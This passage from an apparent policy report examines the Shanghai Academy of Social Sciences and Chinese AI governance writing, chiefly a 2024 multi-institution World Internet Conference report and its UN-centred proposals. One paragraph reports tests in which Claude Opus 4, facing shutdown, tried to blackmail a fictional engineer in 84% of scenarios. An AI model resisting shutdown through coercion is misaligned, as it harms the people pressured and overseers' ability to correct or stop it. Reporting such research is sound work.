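The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, builds and tests AI systems. Its OpenCompass platform evaluates AI models, and its researchers have published tests of whether a model will produce toxic content, help someone make weapons or manipulate people. Ding's plan for sorting products by risk would need tests like these, since officials can't put a model in the right category without knowing what it can do.

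### The search for Chinese counterparts to AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023 to study advanced AI and test it for dangerous abilities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) identifies Chinese institutions that foreign institutes might work with, and its summary table names five leading candidates:

- CAICT, for testing AI models;
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research, testing and international cooperation;
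- TC260, a national committee on cyber-security standards, for safety standards;
- the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, for international cooperation;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also for international cooperation.

SASS is not among them. It is also not in the longer summary, which covers every candidate the researchers found, including several they considered less suitable.

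To qualify, an institution had to do at least one of the main jobs of the British and American institutes: technical research, setting standards or promoting cooperation on AI safety. If AI safety was only a small part of its work, the researchers looked for more than one sign of activity, such as several publications. The institution also had to be part of the Chinese government or closely linked to it. The researchers looked for candidates in English-language studies of Chinese AI policy and Chinese government documents, and also used search engines.

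SASS easily meets the criterion of government links. Its lack of technical research would not have ruled it out, as the Tsinghua institute mainly studies policy. But that institute organises an international forum on AI governance, and its leaders have spoken repeatedly about extreme risks from AI. Ding's essay deals with accidents, public trust and the growth of an industry, so it would count for little under these criteria.

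The researchers give no reason for leaving SASS out, and they may have missed relevant work. Their Chinese searches paired the term for "AI safety" with words such as "testing", "standards" and "international cooperation", so they could easily have missed an essay like Ding's, which is about governance and risk. They were also looking for partners for foreign safety institutes, and an academy can give a city good advice on insurance or public purchasing without being a suitable partner.

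Several of the bodies in the paper have more direct power over AI than SASS does. TC260 writes the standards that companies use to test their models, and CAICT runs tests itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China must review a generative AI product before a company can offer it to the public. The researchers thought it was the body most likely to block an unsafe model, but an undesirable partner because of its central role in censorship. The journalism institute's research base for this regulator may give SASS a way to influence national policy as well as Shanghai's.

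## What the academy has written on global AI rules

The academy's main publication on international AI rules is the *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, a joint work with 14 other institutions released through the World Internet Conference on 22 November 2024. The report reviews the rules that governments, companies and international bodies have made so far, sets out ten problems, and proposes a system centred on the United Nations.

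### Who wrote the 2024 report

The title page names institutions but no people. SASS comes first, followed by Wuhan University and Tongji University. The others include CAICT, Fudan University and CASS's Institute of World Economics and Politics. The preface credits experts from 11 of the 15 institutions and refers to the rest only as other think tanks and universities. No chapter carries a separate credit, so readers can't attribute any single sentence to SASS. The academy's name on the whole text suggests little more than that it accepted the argument. Signed articles, such as Ding's essay on city policy, are a better guide to what its researchers think.

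Being listed first on the AI report is also weaker evidence that SASS led the work than it looks. SASS has worked with Wuhan University and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, since at least 2018, when the three held a forum on cyberspace rules, according to Wuhan University. In 2019 they released a paper on national sovereignty online that listed the Beijing institute first. The second version, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), listed Wuhan University first, and the 2024 AI report listed SASS first. The three may take turns being listed first, though SASS could also have done most of the work on the AI report.

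### Fragmented rules and the AI divide

The institutions define global AI governance as a process in which international organisations, governments, companies, non-governmental groups and others jointly develop and apply principles, standards, laws and institutions to keep AI secure and its use peaceful. This definition is broad enough to include a company's ethics committee as well as a treaty.

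It does not include military AI, which the institutions leave to separate international talks. Military and civilian AI are hard to separate in practice because armed forces can use the same models as everyone else. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan note in their July 2026 report that in 2025 the US Defense Department combined Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, with software from the defence contractor Palantir.

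According to the 15 institutions, countries already agree on general principles but differ over the details, and the bodies that make the rules are badly fragmented. Rich countries are home to many of the big AI companies, and their forums are older and more influential. Most developing countries have no leading AI company and little say in the rules, and are more concerned with getting access to the technology. The institutions call this gap the AI divide and think it is widening.

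Yao and colleagues report that only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material to train a model on. A health service that works in one of the other languages can't expect much from a foreign model, even if the international rules are fair.

The institutions blame "some countries" for technological blockades and exclusive blocs. They don't name the United States there, but their summary of American policy includes export controls on advanced chips. Their criticism is one-sided. The passage on China lists only achievements, including what they call the world's first legislation on generative AI, and they never discuss censorship or state surveillance.

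The ten issues range from geopolitics to copyright:

| Issue | What the institutions include |
|---|---|
| National sovereignty | Dependence on foreign technology, data and supply chains |
| Social change | Productivity, jobs, energy use; dangers in chemistry, biology and nuclear energy |
| Innovation and industry | Research, computing power, standards, chip supply |
| Emotions and bioethics | Attachment to AI, addiction, loss of control |
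| Content | False answers, deepfakes, feeds that narrow people's views |
| Models and algorithms | Explainability, reliability, bias, attacks |
| Data and privacy | Improper collection, poor training data, leaks |
| Product liability | Faults by designers, operators, manufacturers or users |
| Intellectual property | Patents, ownership of AI output, copyrighted training data |
| The AI divide | Unequal access and barriers to cooperation |

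Most of these entries describe a problem without proposing a solution. On liability, for example, the institutions explain that an AI product involves several companies and that it is hard to tell which is at fault. Ding started with the same problem in 2022 and proposed a plan for paying the injured person.

### Where the severe risks appear

The two gravest dangers have no headings of their own. The institutions put loss of control, meaning that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, under emotions and bioethics, after emotional attachment and addiction. They mention it once, as something ethics rules should prevent. Dangers in chemistry, biology and nuclear energy come under social change, between AI's harm to the environment and unemployment. In the later passage on managing security risks, the institutions call for a common way of assessing those risks, but they name neither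 danger and set no limit at which a developer would have to stop.

The report therefore offers very little help to a government that wants to know how to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack. The institutions may still have thought such risks were important. The ethics passage begins with issues that "threaten human survival and development", and the appendix lists the Bletchley Declaration, the product of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and a 2024 statement from Beijing on red lines for AI, so the drafters knew about the debate. The placement of these risks in the report may also reflect a compromise, or the way the 15 institutions divided up the work.

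Later work at two of the universities that signed the report supports the same conclusion. At Wuhan, Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, call for human oversight and "kill switches" in critical systems. At Fudan, Yao and colleagues write at length about loss of control and deception. They cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of scenarios. Both concerns would be hard to guess from the 2024 report, which is an equally poor guide to SASS's priorities.

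### Three principles and six lines of action

The institutions want global AI rules to be based on three principles. National sovereignty means that each country chooses how to develop and govern AI, foreign suppliers respect its laws, and nobody uses AI to interfere in its internal affairs. Balancing development and security means that governments encourage innovation but apply safety measures according to risk, from research through to use. Equality means that all countries have the same rights, opportunities and rules, with shared technology and open markets.

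Sovereignty and security can conflict, because a country free to choose its own rules could refuse an international inspection of a dangerous model. The institutions do not say which principle should take priority in that case.

They go on to propose six lines of action:

- put people first, respect human rights and use AI for sustainable development;
- follow international law and stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI;
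- spread AI through industry and provide developing countries with computing power and algorithms;
- manage security risks, with a common assessment framework under the UN;
- help poorer countries build skills and gain a stronger voice;
- improve global institutions, with the UN as the main channel.

The last of these contains the most concrete proposals. The institutions propose a new international body within the UN framework to coordinate major issues in AI development, security and governance, but they don't explain who would pay for it, how its members would vote or whether it could inspect anything. They also give "crucial roles" to the International Organization for Standardization, the World Economic Forum and the World Internet Conference, which published the report and would benefit from such a role.

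Major powers would meanwhile set up emergency contacts and manage their competition in AI. This is the most practical idea in the report, because two governments can do it without waiting for everyone else or agreeing on values. If an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid, a quick call might establish that no government had ordered it. Excluding military AI is a serious weakness here, since a mistake about a weapon would be even more dangerous.

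### What was already Chinese policy

Little of this was new, since the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already asked AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws and had backed UN discussions on an international AI institution. The Initiative also called for equal rights, opportunities and rules, as *Wenhui Daily* noted in a July 2024 commentary, and the 15 institutions repeat that wording almost exactly.

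They also share much with the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, released at WAIC in July 2024. The Declaration calls for technology transfer, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure and fewer technical barriers, according to a Xinhua commentary from that month. The institutions turn the infrastructure point into a proposal to supply developing countries with computing power and algorithms, but set no budget or target for it.

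The academy's main additions are the emergency contacts and the survey of specific problems, from emotional dependence on chatbots to the ownership of AI-generated work. A reader who knew the two official documents would learn more from the ten issues than from the principles.

### The case for sovereignty and the UN

The argument for sovereignty goes back to the papers of 2019 and 2020. In the first, China Daily (2019) reported, SASS and its two partners argued that cyberspace had merged with physical life and become a new territory of the modern state. A state that protects its citizens on the street should therefore be able to protect them online. Countries also differ in their laws, culture and level of development, so a rule that suits one may not suit another. The principle has a clear appeal for a small country that buys all its AI from abroad, because without it a foreign company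 or government could in effect decide what the country's schools and hospitals may use.

Supporters of the UN's role argue that no country can control AI's risks alone because AI crosses borders, and that rules will be fairer if every country helps write them. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) make this case in *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to dominate rule-making, and point out that the Dutch invited more than 80 countries to a 2023 summit on military AI but not Russia. The UN can also reach agreement on broad aims. All 193 members of UNESCO, its cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In 2024 the General Assembly passed by consensus China's resolution on helping countries build AI skills, the Chinese news site Huanqiu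 reported.

Agreement on binding rules is much slower. Yao and colleagues write that UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have produced nothing legally binding, partly because decisions require consensus and a few countries can block them. They also accept that a single, demanding global framework is unlikely soon, and suggest starting with narrower agreements on disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. This is a sensible response to the criticism that progress is slow, but it would mean giving up much of what the 15 institutions hoped for.

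Enforcement is a harder problem. UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, and a UN body that only coordinates could not make a company or a powerful state withdraw an unsafe model. Supporters can answer that common standards come first and that governments can then write them into national law. But this works only where governments want to enforce the standards, and the sovereignty principle would leave that choice to them.

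Critics also see sovereignty as a cover for state control. China runs one of the world's most extensive systems of online censorship, and a right to govern the internet without outside interference protects that system as well as citizens' data. SASS and its partners replied in the 2019 paper that sovereignty does not mean closing or splitting cyberspace, and that countries should negotiate common rules at the UN as equals. This answers the fear that each country will cut itself off, but not the complaint about censorship, because a government can silence its critics while staying connected to the world.

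The 2024 report also leaves open what should happen when a government uses AI against its own people. In it, the institutions endorse human rights, democracy and freedom, but they list linking AI with those values as one of the things that set developed countries apart.

A country that has chosen AI sovereignty can still depend on foreign technology. Malaysia is building a national AI system, but Yao and colleagues report that one Malaysian company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Open models give a country more freedom than a rented service does, but the Fudan researchers warn that cooperation should not create a new form of dependence. Their warning applies to Chinese suppliers as much as American ones.

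### Later World Internet Conference reports

SASS has been much less visible in the conference's later work on AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, came out at the conference's summit in Wuzhen in November 2025. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the project with the British-based researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to China Daily (2025). The long list of contributors does not include SASS. Its absence is not unusual, as only five of the 15 institutions from 2024 appear on the list, counting CASS, which took part through a different unit.

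Zeng and colleagues also want a system centred on the UN, but they give major global risks a separate section. They report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of the increase may come from wider use of AI and closer attention to it, so the figures don't show that individual systems have become more dangerous.

CAICT and the International AI Governance Association produced another report from the same summit, on AI standards, according to SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*.

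The World Internet Conference's think-tank programme has about 60 members. China Daily (2025) lists Fudan and Renmin University among the members that wrote the programme's April 2025 reports, and Wuhan University and the research arms of state telecoms companies among those that wrote the July 2025 reports. It does not list SASS for either round. *WIC Think Tank Cooperation Program releases research outcomes at 2026 Asia-Pacific Summit*, which BCCCI reposted from China Daily's website, does not list SASS among the April 2026 authors either. SASS may still be a member, since most members did not publish in any given round.

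In November 2026 the conference released a report on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Zeng said it maps the risks and identifies gaps in current rules, according to People's Daily. The conference also issued an 18-point initiative on open AI, Science and Technology Daily reported. It is unclear whether SASS contributed to either.

### Which proposals have moved

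The UN has taken steps towards the system the 15 institutions wanted. It has appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI and held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Yao and colleagues. UN members had already agreed on both in 2024, before the report came out. The panel advises and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, so neither is the coordinating body the institutions proposed.

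In July 2025 China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A year later Yao and colleagues still described it as a plan, aimed mainly at developing countries. It only partly matches the 2024 proposal. An organisation that China sets up with willing partners could start work sooner than a UN agency, but it would lack the UN's near-universal membership. The US government might also see it as the kind of exclusive bloc the 15 institutions condemn.

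The idea of emergency contacts is now closer to its original form. After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

None of this is evidence that the report influenced either government. China had supported an international AI institution since 2023, and rival powers have kept hotlines for emergencies since the Cold War.
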